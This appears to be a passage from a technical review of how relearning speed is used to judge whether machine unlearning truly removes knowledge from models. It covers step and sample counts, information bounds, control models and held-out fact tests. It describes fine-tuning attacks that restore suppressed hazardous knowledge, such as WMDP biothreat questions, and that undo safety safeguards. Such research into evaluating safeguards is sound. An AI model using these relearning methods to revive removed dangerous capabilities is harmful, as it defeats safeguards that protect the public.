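### Steps, samples, learning rate and distance

The experimenter's choices change the speed of relearning even if the mechanism stays the same. Suppose the mechanism is intact and a single weight w suppresses the capability. This weight starts at 1 and must fall to 0.01 before the capability returns. Let the loss be ½kw², where k is its curvature. Each gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate. When k is 1, the step counts are as follows.

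| Learning rate | Steps to recovery | Steps × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 4.6 |

All three runs remove the same suppressor from the same model and move the weight the same distance, about 0.99, but one recovers in seven steps and another needs hundreds. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate removes most of this difference. Curvature affects the step count in the same way. If the curvature k were 0.1, the run at a learning rate of 0.1 would take 459 steps instead of 44.

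The product means something different under Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, even when its gradient is small, so steps times learning rate approximately limits how far it can travel. The bound that Le Priol and colleagues used covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and they extend the analysis to versions with momentum but not to Adam. The analysis therefore does not formally cover the grammar experiments of Jain and colleagues, who used a variant of Adam.

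The distance between the weights before and after relearning is no better as a measure of how much had to change. It tends to grow with the length of the run, as it did when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their models, and it leaves out any change that is later reversed.

The number of steps equals the number of samples only if every step uses one new example, as in the simulations of Le Priol and colleagues. A hundred steps with batches of 32 use up to 3,200 different examples, while a hundred steps on the same batch of ten use ten examples a hundred times each. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so they tend to reduce the number of steps to recovery but increase the number of examples. Relearning then looks faster if measured in steps and slower if measured in examples.

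Repeated steps on the same examples also affect models differently. Scherrer and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on small samples from a changed system. With very few examples, the networks that used every variable overfitted after a single update, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones, while the causal networks kept improving over several updates. So a model can learn from few samples because it takes many steps on each, and an experimenter who allows only one pass over the data would miss this.

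Deeb and Roger consider step and sample counts hard to interpret. In their own test, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that recovered the most, so that their result would not depend on an unlucky choice. This measures how much the best attack they tried can recover, but not how quickly.

### Counting the information in the relearning data

The number of samples supports a stronger argument than the number of steps, because we can calculate the most information the samples could have given the model. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, so ten answers carry at most 20 bits.

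Suppose the suppressed model, the ten questions and the training procedure, including its random choices, are fixed. The relearned model then depends only on the ten answers. There are 4¹⁰ possible sets of answers, so relearning can produce at most about a million different models. Suppose the relearned model is then tested on 100 other four-option facts, none of which anyone could guess from the others or from general knowledge. These have 4¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys, so a full key takes 200 bits. If the model gets them all right, the ten answers can account for at most 20 of those bits, and at least 180 must have been in the suppressed model's weights.

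The argument survives imperfect recall. Information theory gives the least information needed to answer a four-option question with accuracy a as

2 − H(a) − (1 − a)·log₂3 bits

where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. At 70% accuracy this is 0.64 bits, or 64 bits for 100 questions, still more than three times what ten answers can carry. With only 30 held-out questions, however, 20 bits would be just enough. A test that relies on this argument therefore needs many more held-out facts than retraining facts.

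It also requires counting all the information that goes into training. The text of a question can reveal facts, in which case the data contain more information than the answers alone. The experimenter's choices can also add information. Picking the best of eight learning rates by their results on the held-out facts adds at most three bits, which is negligible compared with 64 but would matter in a very small test.

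The 20 bits can still have a large effect if they only have to select something the model already has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be correctly answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows the model which kind of answer is wanted, and it can then do many other sums. Similarly, ten facts could be enough to show a suppressed model that it should answer truthfully, and it would then recover a hundred others too.

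Counting bits is less useful for Deeb and Roger's experiment. They retrained models on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others, recovering at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, for facts learned in pretraining. With four options per question, the retraining answers could carry 1,256 bits, four times the 314 bits in a complete key to the test. Their conclusion that the facts were still in the weights therefore depends entirely on the retraining facts being independent of the test facts. If retraining on only ten facts had recovered as much accuracy, the conclusion would hold even if those ten had been chosen to reveal as much as possible about the test answers.

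An intact mechanism or a residual trace could hold the missing 180 bits, and so could adjacent knowledge if the facts were less independent than the experimenter thought. The calculation, like the held-out test, suits facts better than skills, because skills have no answer key.

Where one cannot calculate a ceiling, one can try to measure what the data taught. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as

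EDL = Σ [ℓᵢ − L_test]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples from the same distribution. With losses in bits, the sum is an estimate of how much generalisable information training wrote into the weights. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the corresponding area to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained model.

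A model that starts at chance on four-option questions has a loss of two bits on each. If five examples are enough to unlock everything, the area under its loss curve is 10 bits. If the model instead has to be taught 100 unrelated facts, each adds two bits the first time it appears, and the area is 200 bits. Covering all 100 facts with randomly drawn examples would take about 519 draws on average. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of toy model to argue that teaching should show a phase in which each new example adds more usable information than the last, until the data cover the whole subject.

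Donoway and colleagues note that the measure depends on the training algorithm, so comparing two models requires the same algorithm for both. A model also has to learn the format of the answers, which produces a quick early drop in loss unrelated to the capability, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. That advice also applies to relearning curves, since a suppressed model that has only lost the habit of answering in a certain format will improve very fast at first. The toy models are deliberately simple, and they leave the evidence from real language models to a companion paper.

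Restricting the number of weights that training may change also limits how much information relearning can add to a model. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the missing performance on a task. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, while a single rank-8 LoRA correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can hold about two million. Relearning by changing so few parameters would therefore be much better evidence that a capability survived than relearning in a small number of LoRA steps.

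### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the area above the final loss as a score for unlearning. Earlier work had timed relearning in seconds. They train the suppressed model on the forget set for K steps and add up its excess loss along the way:

RCD = Σ [L(after t steps) − L_best], for t from 0 to K

L_best is the loss of a model fully trained on the forget set. A high score means slow relearning, which Tran and Woo take as a sign that little influence of the forgotten data remains. The calculation resembles excess description length, but the model sees the same data repeatedly and the sum runs over steps. The area is therefore not a number of bits, and it does not measure how much of the recovered capability came from the data.

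Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on the score for ordinary gradient descent and a convex loss:

RCD ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) · (L_start − L_best)

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the suppressed model's weights. Their ratio λ₁/λ_d, called the condition number, is large when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. At a learning rate of 1/λ₁, each step removes at least a fraction λ_d/λ₁ of the excess loss, and summing the excess that remains after each step gives the formula. With an initial excess of 2, the score is at most 20 if the condition number is 10, and at most 2,000 if it is 1,000.

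Either factor can change while the mechanism stays the same. Continuing gradient ascent after a model has stopped giving the right answers makes it more confidently wrong. If the initial excess rises from 2 to 20, the limit on the score rises tenfold even if the model loses nothing more. The delay that Luo and colleagues saw after longer suppression fits this pattern.

Curvature can change without any change in behaviour. A model that computes a·b·x gives the same outputs with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But for a squared-error loss whose best solution is ab = 1, the largest curvature goes from 2 to about 100, so gradient descent needs a learning rate about fifty times smaller to stay stable. The smallest curvature is zero in both cases, because one weight can grow while the other shrinks without affecting the output. Large networks have many such flat directions, which would make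 the condition number infinite, and the limit would then rule nothing out. Tran and Woo avoid this by assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

Tran and Woo's experiments show that a method can also score high on relearning delay while damaging the model. They used several methods to make image classifiers unlearn part of their training data, and compared the results with models retrained from scratch on the rest. One method, SalUn, scored high on delay. But when the forget set was a random 30% of one image collection, the SalUn model's accuracy on the data it was supposed to keep was 57%, against 93% for the retrained model. A badly damaged model would be slow to learn almost anything, so its slowness is weak evidence that it forgot the right data. Tran and Woo therefore judge methods on delay and accuracy together.

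The ranking of methods was mostly stable at learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, although the scores were closer together at the smaller rates when the forget set consisted of whole classes. At a small enough rate, the loss hardly falls within K steps, so the score is roughly K times the initial excess loss. It then measures only how badly the model did before relearning, which an ordinary test would already show.

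The optimiser may matter more than the learning rate. Tran and Woo's own unlearning method uses gradient ascent and mixes random noise into the weights to raise both factors in the formula. Classifiers unlearned this way had high scores when relearned with gradient descent. Tran and Woo then added the same components to two existing methods for stopping Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from producing nude images. They relearned these models with Adam because gradient descent alone could not train them. With the added components, the models produced fewer nude images, but their scores fell from 538 to 517 for one method and from 530 to 507 for the other, meaning the models relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to the dynamics of Adam. The type of model and the task also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the optimiser's effect.

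## Comparison with models that never had the capability

Whether relearning is fast depends on how many steps the same training takes to teach the capability to a model that never had it. Relearning in 200 steps is fast if that model needs 20,000, but not if it also needs 200.

### From relearn time to a ratio

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used relearn time to test whether image classifiers had forgotten part of their training data. They define forgetting by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Let D be the full training data, D_r the retain set, w the trained weights and S the procedure that scrubs them. S₀ is a reference procedure that does not depend on the forget set. For any quantity f that someone could calculate from the weights, forgetting is complete if

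KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. Under the definition, information about the forget set counts only if the retain set could not have supplied it. For example, knowing that an unseen face has two eyes doesn't count, because anyone could guess that from other faces. In one experiment, a model retrained without 100 photographs of one celebrity still recognised about 85% of them, because it had seen other photographs of the same person.

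Golatkar and colleagues made small classifiers forget either a whole class or 100 images from it, then trained them on the forgotten images. They measured relearn time as the number of epochs, or passes through the data, until the loss fell to a fixed threshold. The classifiers relearned quickly after each of the four simple methods tested. One of these, called hiding, only deleted the forgotten class's row from the final layer, so the mechanism in the earlier layers is known to be intact. Golatkar and colleagues' own methods add noise to the weights. Models scrubbed this way took longer to relearn, closer to the time taken by a model that never saw the images. The researchers call slow relearning ideal, but their definition requires the same speed as a model that never saw the images, so a model that relearned much more slowly would also fail it.

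Later work on forgetting whole classes took up the measure, including Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, whose method trains a model on noise designed to maximise its error on the unwanted class and then repairs the damage to the others. Some of the same researchers found a problem with counting the time to full recovery. As Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) report in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, unlearned models sometimes regained much of their accuracy in very few steps but did not reach the original level for a long time. They therefore count the steps until a model comes within a margin of the original accuracy, usually 5% to 10%, and divide by the count for a model retrained without the data:

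AIN = steps for the suppressed model / steps for the retrained model

This ratio is called the Anamnesis Index. A value near 1 is best, and a value well below 1 suggests that the model retains information it was meant to forget. A value far above 1 suggests that unlearning changed the weights so much that an outsider could detect the change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one method scored 0.81 and another 0.11. The 0.11 score is hard to interpret because that model's accuracy on the nine classes it should have kept had fallen to 20%.

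The ratio also fails when the control relearns too quickly to time. On two other networks it came to 211 and 212, which Chundawat and colleagues attribute to the retrained model reaching the target within one epoch. A more serious error is that the ratio can be perfect for a model that still has the capability. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network scored a perfect 1 even though it still recognised the supposedly forgotten digit 99.4% of the time. If the control relearns in the shortest time the experiment can record, a model that forgot nothing gets the same relearning time.

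The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls it unsuitable because performance on forgotten data is easy to retrieve. But easy retrieval would be a reason to distrust the unlearning methods, unless models that never saw the data learn it just as easily. Deeb and Roger make the more basic objection that relearn time has no reliable baseline. The number of steps or samples a model needs to recover a fact doesn't show whether unlearning had hidden the fact or removed it.

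### What each baseline controls for

| Baseline | Controls for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model after the same relearning | The effect of relearning on a model that has the capability | What the relearning data would teach a model without it |
| Model retrained from scratch on the retain set | General ability and adjacent knowledge | Side effects of the suppression procedure |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | General ability, and the adjacent knowledge that the filter let through | Adjacent knowledge that the filter removed |
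| Model pretrained on a neighbouring task | Skills that the two tasks share | Related skills that only the suppressed model practised |

Deeb and Roger use the original model as their baseline. Their recovery rate is the suppressed model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This corrects for anything that retraining does to both models, such as teaching them the answer format. But a suppressed model that only guesses still has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 75% on four-option questions, that rate is one third. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of 66%, which is 82% of the way from the guessing score of 25% to the original model's score. The method also assumes that a model that never learned the facts would gain no accuracy on the held-out ones. Deeb and Roger checked this assumption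 with invented birthdays.

A retrained model supplies a lower reference point, but it differs from the suppressed model in more than its data. Training is random, so two models trained on the same data can relearn at different speeds. *RULER* (2026), a set of measures for comparing activations, reduces this problem by training the original and retrained models from the same random seed. The suppression procedure can also slow relearning by itself if it leaves the model confidently wrong. Applying the same procedure to the retrained model would separate this effect from a difference in what the two models know.

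Jain and colleagues taught a model to count a's after it had learned to count b's, and that model is a baseline of the fourth kind. Their story model pretrained without plot twists is a baseline of the third kind, which takes little compute to train at that small scale.

### Recovery beyond the control

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) measured how much more an unlearned classifier recovers than a retrained one. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a score for each class. The researchers froze the extractor and trained only the head, without using any images. They drew random vectors, classified them with the head, and used those it classified most confidently as training examples of the retained classes. They relabelled the least certain ones as the forgotten class,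 since these probably lie near the boundaries between classes.

Their Relearning Score combines two quantities:

RS = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f)

R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the others. Including R_r prevents a head from scoring well by assigning every image to the forgotten class. They then subtract the score of a model retrained without the same class:

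ΔRS = RS(suppressed) − RS(retrained)

RS measures absolute recoverability, and ΔRS measures the excess over the control. The correction is large because the retrained models also improved. Their average accuracy on the class they had never seen rose from 0 to 32.7% on CIFAR-10 and to 39.4% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The features a network learns for telling other classes apart evidently help considerably in distinguishing a new one.

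The results for SCRUB, an established unlearning method, show why the control matters. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0 to 33.2% without any real images, while its accuracy on the other classes fell from 94.3% to 91.1%. The retrained model reached 32.7% with a similar loss on the other classes, and both sets of averages give an RS of about 0.49. SCRUB's recovery is therefore not good evidence that it had only suppressed the class. Models unlearned with another method, DELETE, reached 95.2%, and generic features cannot explain a gap of more than 60 points over the control.

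On TinyImageNet, models from eight of the ten unlearning methods recovered less of the forgotten class on average than the control did. Dehghani and colleagues report each method's highest ΔRS among ten forgotten classes, which was only 0.02 for Boundary Shrink. With 50 test images per class, that is indistinguishable from no excess over the control. The same models had an RS of up to 0.62, which would suggest substantial recovery without the control.

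The excess also depends on how the experimenter relearns the class. Dehghani and colleagues ran an earlier attack that uses five real images to rebuild the forgotten class's part of the head. Under this attack, the TinyImageNet control reached 4.2%, while the Boundary Shrink models reached 48.2%. Both learned from the same number of images, so the images alone cannot account for the difference. The suppressed models had kept something about the class that the random vectors did not reveal. A zero excess therefore shows only that the models did not differ under one relearning procedure.

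The result can also depend on the dataset. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained image generators on the retain set while pushing the gradients for the retain and forget sets to be at right angles. They then compared how fast these models and a control trained only on the retain set relearned the forgotten data. On MNIST, where the model had to forget a digit, the unlearned model recovered more slowly than the control, and Mandal and Gottwald conclude that it had really forgotten. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the forget sets included male faces and faces with glasses. There the unlearned model recovered faster than the control, and they conclude that it still encoded the forgotten data. The CelebA result is easier to interpret, since a model with no trace of the data would be unlikely to relearn it faster than the control. Slower relearning on MNIST is weaker evidence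 of deletion, since a damaged model can be slow to learn anything.

### Language models pretrained on filtered data

Filtering a language model's pretraining data produces a control that lacks the capability because it had little chance to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used the same architecture and amount of training, 550 billion tokens, as for an unfiltered model, repeating a little of the filtered data to reach that total.

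Their filter uses a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stronger version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker version applied the same rule for most of training. For the last 50 billion tokens, a classifier checked the flagged documents, and they kept the ones it labeled harmless.

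O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that test harmless biology knowledge correlated with dangerous knowledge. They stopped training the unfiltered model when it answered about half of the questions correctly, twice the rate of guessing. They then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training substantially, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues cite undid such safeguards in several hundred steps or fewer.

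The paper is mainly about safeguards, but it is also useful evidence about relearning. The budget of 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, but far more than most relearning experiments use. If a model that lacks the subject learns it only slowly from that much text, a few hundred steps are unlikely to teach it in full. An unlearned model that recovers in a few hundred steps must be drawing on something it already had.

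That something could still be adjacent knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of filtering too much, and a rule that drops documents containing words like "pathogen" also removes ordinary biology. The following invented figures show how much this could matter. They give accuracy on four-option questions for one suppressed model and two controls, one pretrained without any text that mentions pathogens and the other on everything except the dangerous material.

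| Relearning steps | Suppressed model | Control with broad filter | Control with narrow filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 48% | 28% | 45% |
| 500 | 60% | 36% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 50% | 65% |

After 100 steps, the suppressed model is 20 points ahead of the control with the broad filter but only 3 points ahead of the control with the narrow filter, a lead that could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions. The other 17 points come from knowledge of general biology, which the suppressed model and the narrow-filter control both have. An experimenter with only the broad-filter control would mistake relearning from general biology for recovery of dangerous knowledge the model had kept. But dangerous text that slips through the narrow filter would give that control a head start and hide a real difference.

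### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that O'Brien and colleagues used for training, so most of the added computation is in the extra pretraining run. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for each of their models. By the same rule, a control for a frontier model would take about as much computation as training the model itself. A developer would need a separate control for every capability tested, and several to measure the variation between runs. Deeb and Roger call filtering the data and repeating pretraining impractical.

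Researchers can avoid training a separate control model by teaching a model new facts, making it unlearn them, and then retraining it on them. The model from before the facts were added is an almost ideal never-trained control, because it has the same general ability and adjacent knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with randomly generated names and years of birth. But they found signs that unlearning is more robust for facts learned in fine-tuning than for facts learned in pretraining, so relearning speed measured on added facts may be a poor guide to how fast pretrained knowledge returns.

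Testing on held-out facts removes the need for a control on every run, provided the facts are independent. Chundawat et al., in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, propose a score called zero retrain forgetting, which needs no retrained model and so can still be used after deployment. It reduces the compute needed for evaluation, but it can't show how quickly a model never trained on the data would have learned it.

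O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can suppress knowledge of biological threats in the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the control without paying for pretraining. The released models cover only this subject and one size, 6.9 billion parameters.

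## Reconstruction from adjacent knowledge

A model can quickly relearn a suppressed capability even if fine-tuning destroyed the mechanism behind it, provided that the model kept enough related knowledge. Suppose fine-tuning wipes out the weights that let a model answer questions about one virus. The model still knows general virology, can reason and knows how to answer a four-option question. It learns what kind of answer to give and some of the missing facts from a few training examples. It can infer other facts from what it already knows, and it learns the rest easily because it already has the vocabulary and concepts. Afterwards it may answer like the original model, but using a new mechanism built during relearning.

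Roger summarised his work with Deeb in an online post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. A reader commented that if a "magical scalpel" cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, it might leave a hole of the same shape, and a small amount of Harry Potter text might make everything fall into place again. Roger doubted that such a hole would be safe, because someone misusing the model might be able to infer the missing knowledge from what surrounds it. His example was an edit that replaces every fact with its opposite, which an attacker could undo by swapping the answers. In that case, though, the weights still encode the answers. A clean cut would leave only the surrounding knowledge, and whether that is enough to rebuild the missing part depends on which facts were removed.

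### Three routes to a rebuilt capability

The missing fact may follow from facts that the model kept. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this precise. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes and R a set of rules, such as rules about family relations. Let Ω(K \ U, R) be everything that the rules allow one to deduce from the remaining facts. Unlearning removes a fact k deeply only if

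k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Suppose a developer removes "Beth is Anna's mother" from a model but leaves "Carl is Anna's father" and "Beth is Carl's wife". The removed fact still follows from these two and the rule that a father's wife is the mother, so the removal is superficial. The developer would have to remove one of the other two facts as well. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six patterns of inference, including one in which a fact remains under another name for the same person. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), the widely used benchmarks TOFU and MUSE do not test whether the target can be reconstructed from related knowledge.

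The inference need not be a strict deduction. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a classifier whose forget set includes two circles. A model retrained without those two still classifies them correctly because it learned from the other circles in its training data.

A model can also produce the right answer after relearning because of leakage, when the relearning data contain that answer. Researchers cannot rule this out when they retrain a model on the forget set, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did in some experiments in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied several unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, and then trained it once on the whole forget set. One method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and relearning raised it to about 77%. But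 the same training would probably also raise the score of a model that had never seen the forget set.

Leakage can be harder to spot when the training and test questions are nominally different. Deeb and Roger found that WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, contained two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one is in the relearning data and the other in the test, relearning teaches the answer. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) retrained models on various mixtures of data and found that recovery was strong only when the mixture included the forgotten examples. This is consistent with relearning teaching the facts again, although a suppressor tied closely to those examples could produce the same pattern.

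The speed of relearning may also come from general skills, such as understanding the question or giving an answer in the expected form. In an experiment in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), some models first practised answering several forms of request, using either currencies or unrelated capitals with wrong answers. All the models then read the same plain statements about new capitals. The models that had practised were much better at retrieving the new capitals when asked in those forms, so the practice had taught them how to retrieve the facts. Relearning some facts could likewise restore a lost habit of answering, and with it access to other facts that the model had kept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests the same, reporting that data with the same format but different entities can revive forgotten answers.

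General skills can let a model that never had a capability learn it faster than a model in which it was suppressed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to 91.7% on a task, then scrubbed the task from its weights, which cut the score to 53.4%. The scrubbed model recovered in about 252 steps, while a network with random weights had not learned the task after 1,000. But a pretrained model that had never been adapted to the task learned it in about 75 steps, so the scrubbed model's recovery doesn't show that a mechanism survived. General language skill was evidently enough for fast learning, and the scrubbing may have made the task harder to learn. The comparison is imperfect because the never-adapted model did worse than the scrubbed one on the data meant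 to be retained.

*RepSelect* gives a reason to expect general skills to survive unlearning. The directions in which activations vary most on the forget set are largely shared with harmless text, so unlearning cannot disrupt them without damaging the model's other abilities. They are also the directions that fine-tuning on the forget set naturally restores.

### Why an arbitrary fact is better evidence than a guessable one

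A developer might train a model to stop giving the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, then find that retraining on other facts brings back the right answer, 1975. Juan Carlos succeeded the dictator Francisco Franco, who died that year, so a model that retained the date of Franco's death, or picked it up from the retraining data, could work out the answer without having kept it. By contrast, Deeb and Roger randomly generated the statement that Aidan Li was born in 1965. It can't be inferred from other facts, so a model that answers correctly after relearning on other people's birthdays either kept the fact or made a lucky guess.

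Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a stored copy of a fact answers correctly 95% of the time after relearning, and that a model without a copy answers correctly 90% of the time if the question is guessable and 25% of the time if it is an arbitrary four-option question. A correct answer then favours the stored copy by a factor of 1.06 for the guessable question and 3.8 for the arbitrary one. If the model answers ten independent questions of one kind correctly, the factors become about 1.7 and 630,000.

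A test of stored facts also needs plausible wrong options. If the choices for Aidan Li's birth year were 1765, 1865, 1965 and 2065, any model that knows roughly when people named in its training data live could find the answer.

### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger built their test around arbitrary facts. Their criterion is zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. Checking this directly would require training many models on worlds with different facts, so they estimate it with a held-out test. They randomly split the facts into two parts, T and V, and unlearn both. An attacker who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T then tries to recover V.

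A developer should look for the unlearning method U* that leaves the strongest attack with the lowest accuracy:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ accuracy on V after Attack_T(U(θ)) ]

The expectation E averages over random splits of the facts. Deeb and Roger's attack retrains the model on T, which may also undo whatever hides V.

They used the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3. Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts. They retrained on four parts (628 facts) and tested on the fifth. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, so that success did not depend on repeating the same wording. For each unlearned model, they tried six learning rates for six passes through the data and kept the best result, averaged over two choices of V. The uncertainty from the size of the test sets is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

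| Dataset | Facts | How T and V differ | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Different events | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many academic subjects | Different groups of subjects | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions related to misuse | Different questions, after removal of near-duplicates and skill questions | At least 88% |
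| Random Birthdays | Invented names and birth years, taught by fine-tuning | Different invented people | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

Recovery rates are relative to the original model after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on sentences stating each of the wrong options. They set the strength of unlearning so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. On the Years data, retraining still restored the forgotten facts even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on the retain set down to 25%.

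To check that T and V are independent, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the invented birthdays and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for chance, and keeping the best of many noisy scores could easily account for the difference. The other three datasets have no such control, because Llama 3 learned those facts in pretraining, though Deeb and Roger were cautious in building one of them, WMDP-Deduped, and kept only 785 of 3,260 questions.

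The models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data provide a partial control. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model and an unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, then tested both on held-out questions. The filtered model, which had seen very little about biological threats, reached 45%, and the unfiltered model reached 60%. The filtered model reached 54% when some of its attention-layer weights were rescaled before training, which leaves its outputs unchanged but alters the course of training. Some of its accuracy may come from leakage, since the full WMDP has many overlapping questions. Still, a high score on WMDP-Bio after retraining is poor evidence of retained knowledge without a control to compare it with.

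Even if T reveals nothing about V, the model may infer a recovered fact from related knowledge. The question about Juan Carlos is one of Deeb and Roger's Years questions, and Llama 3's training data must have included many passages that associate the end of Franco's rule with 1975. Unlearning a few sentences about the coronation may have left that knowledge in place. If so, the answer was still in the weights, as Deeb and Roger conclude, but the model would be inferring it instead of using the original mechanism. Their definition of independence covers the rest of the training data, but for pretrained facts they had to rely on judgment to decide whether it held. The pretraining data contains nothing related to the invented birthdays, so the high recovery after RMU on that dataset is the paper's clearest evidence that unlearning left stored facts in place.

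*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that current unlearning methods introduce an inhibitor that operates in certain contexts, and that fine-tuning on any part of the forgotten data removes this shared inhibitor. This would explain why retraining on T recovers V. Deeb and Roger did not test this hypothesis directly, but their results match what it predicts for pretrained facts.

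Later researchers have used the same test to compare unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where their accuracy before retraining is nearly the same, because gains from retraining are hard to interpret when the starting accuracies differ.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning

On the birthdays, however, the recovery rate was under 35% with gradient difference and with training on incorrect answers. The control's accuracy of 31.2% would be a recovery rate of 33% if the original model answered 95% of the questions correctly, so retraining on T gives no evidence that these two methods left anything to recover.

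In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, the recovery disappeared for these two methods. A few bad entries had reversed the conclusion on this dataset, which is a reason to check other datasets carefully.

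Citing Jain and colleagues, Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, unlearning may have deleted the birthdays because the model had learned them only shallowly, and the same could apply to TOFU's fictitious biographies.

A comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests instead that the model must memorise each birth year in isolation because the years are random, so retraining on some has no effect on the others. The facts might then still be in the weights, each hidden separately. Roger called this plausible but pointed out that exact years of historical events also seem fairly isolated, yet retraining recovered them as readily as the answers in WMDP and MMLU. Another reader suggested mixing invented facts into pretraining data, which would help separate the effect of fine-tuning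 from that of randomness.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining on T works when the facts are certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so unlearning could not change the weights that had been trained on the birthdays. They used other invented birthdays as the retain set, which pushed the model to withhold particular people's birthdays while still giving everyone else's. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set to 35%, while accuracy on the retain set was 82%. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on V back to 83%.

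This stress test shows that retraining can uncover facts hidden person by person, which makes it more likely that the low recovery in the ordinary birthday experiment reflects real deletion. But the unlearned model was artificial, and it took many attempts to make unlearning succeed. Everything that hid the birthdays was in the same half of the network, so the test did not cover unlearning that hides each fact in a different part, which Deeb and Roger expect would defeat their method.

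### Facts and skills

Training a model on one part of a skill will usually improve the rest, even if the model never had the skill. A programmer who learns to write a sorting function in Python also learns much of what they need to write a search function, and the same is probably true of a language model. If a model that has unlearned coding is retrained on some programming tasks and then solves others, it may have recovered an old ability or acquired a new one. Deeb and Roger therefore acknowledge that their test does not cover capabilities such as coding. For the same reason, they removed skill questions from WMDP, including questions about the output of a piece of code.

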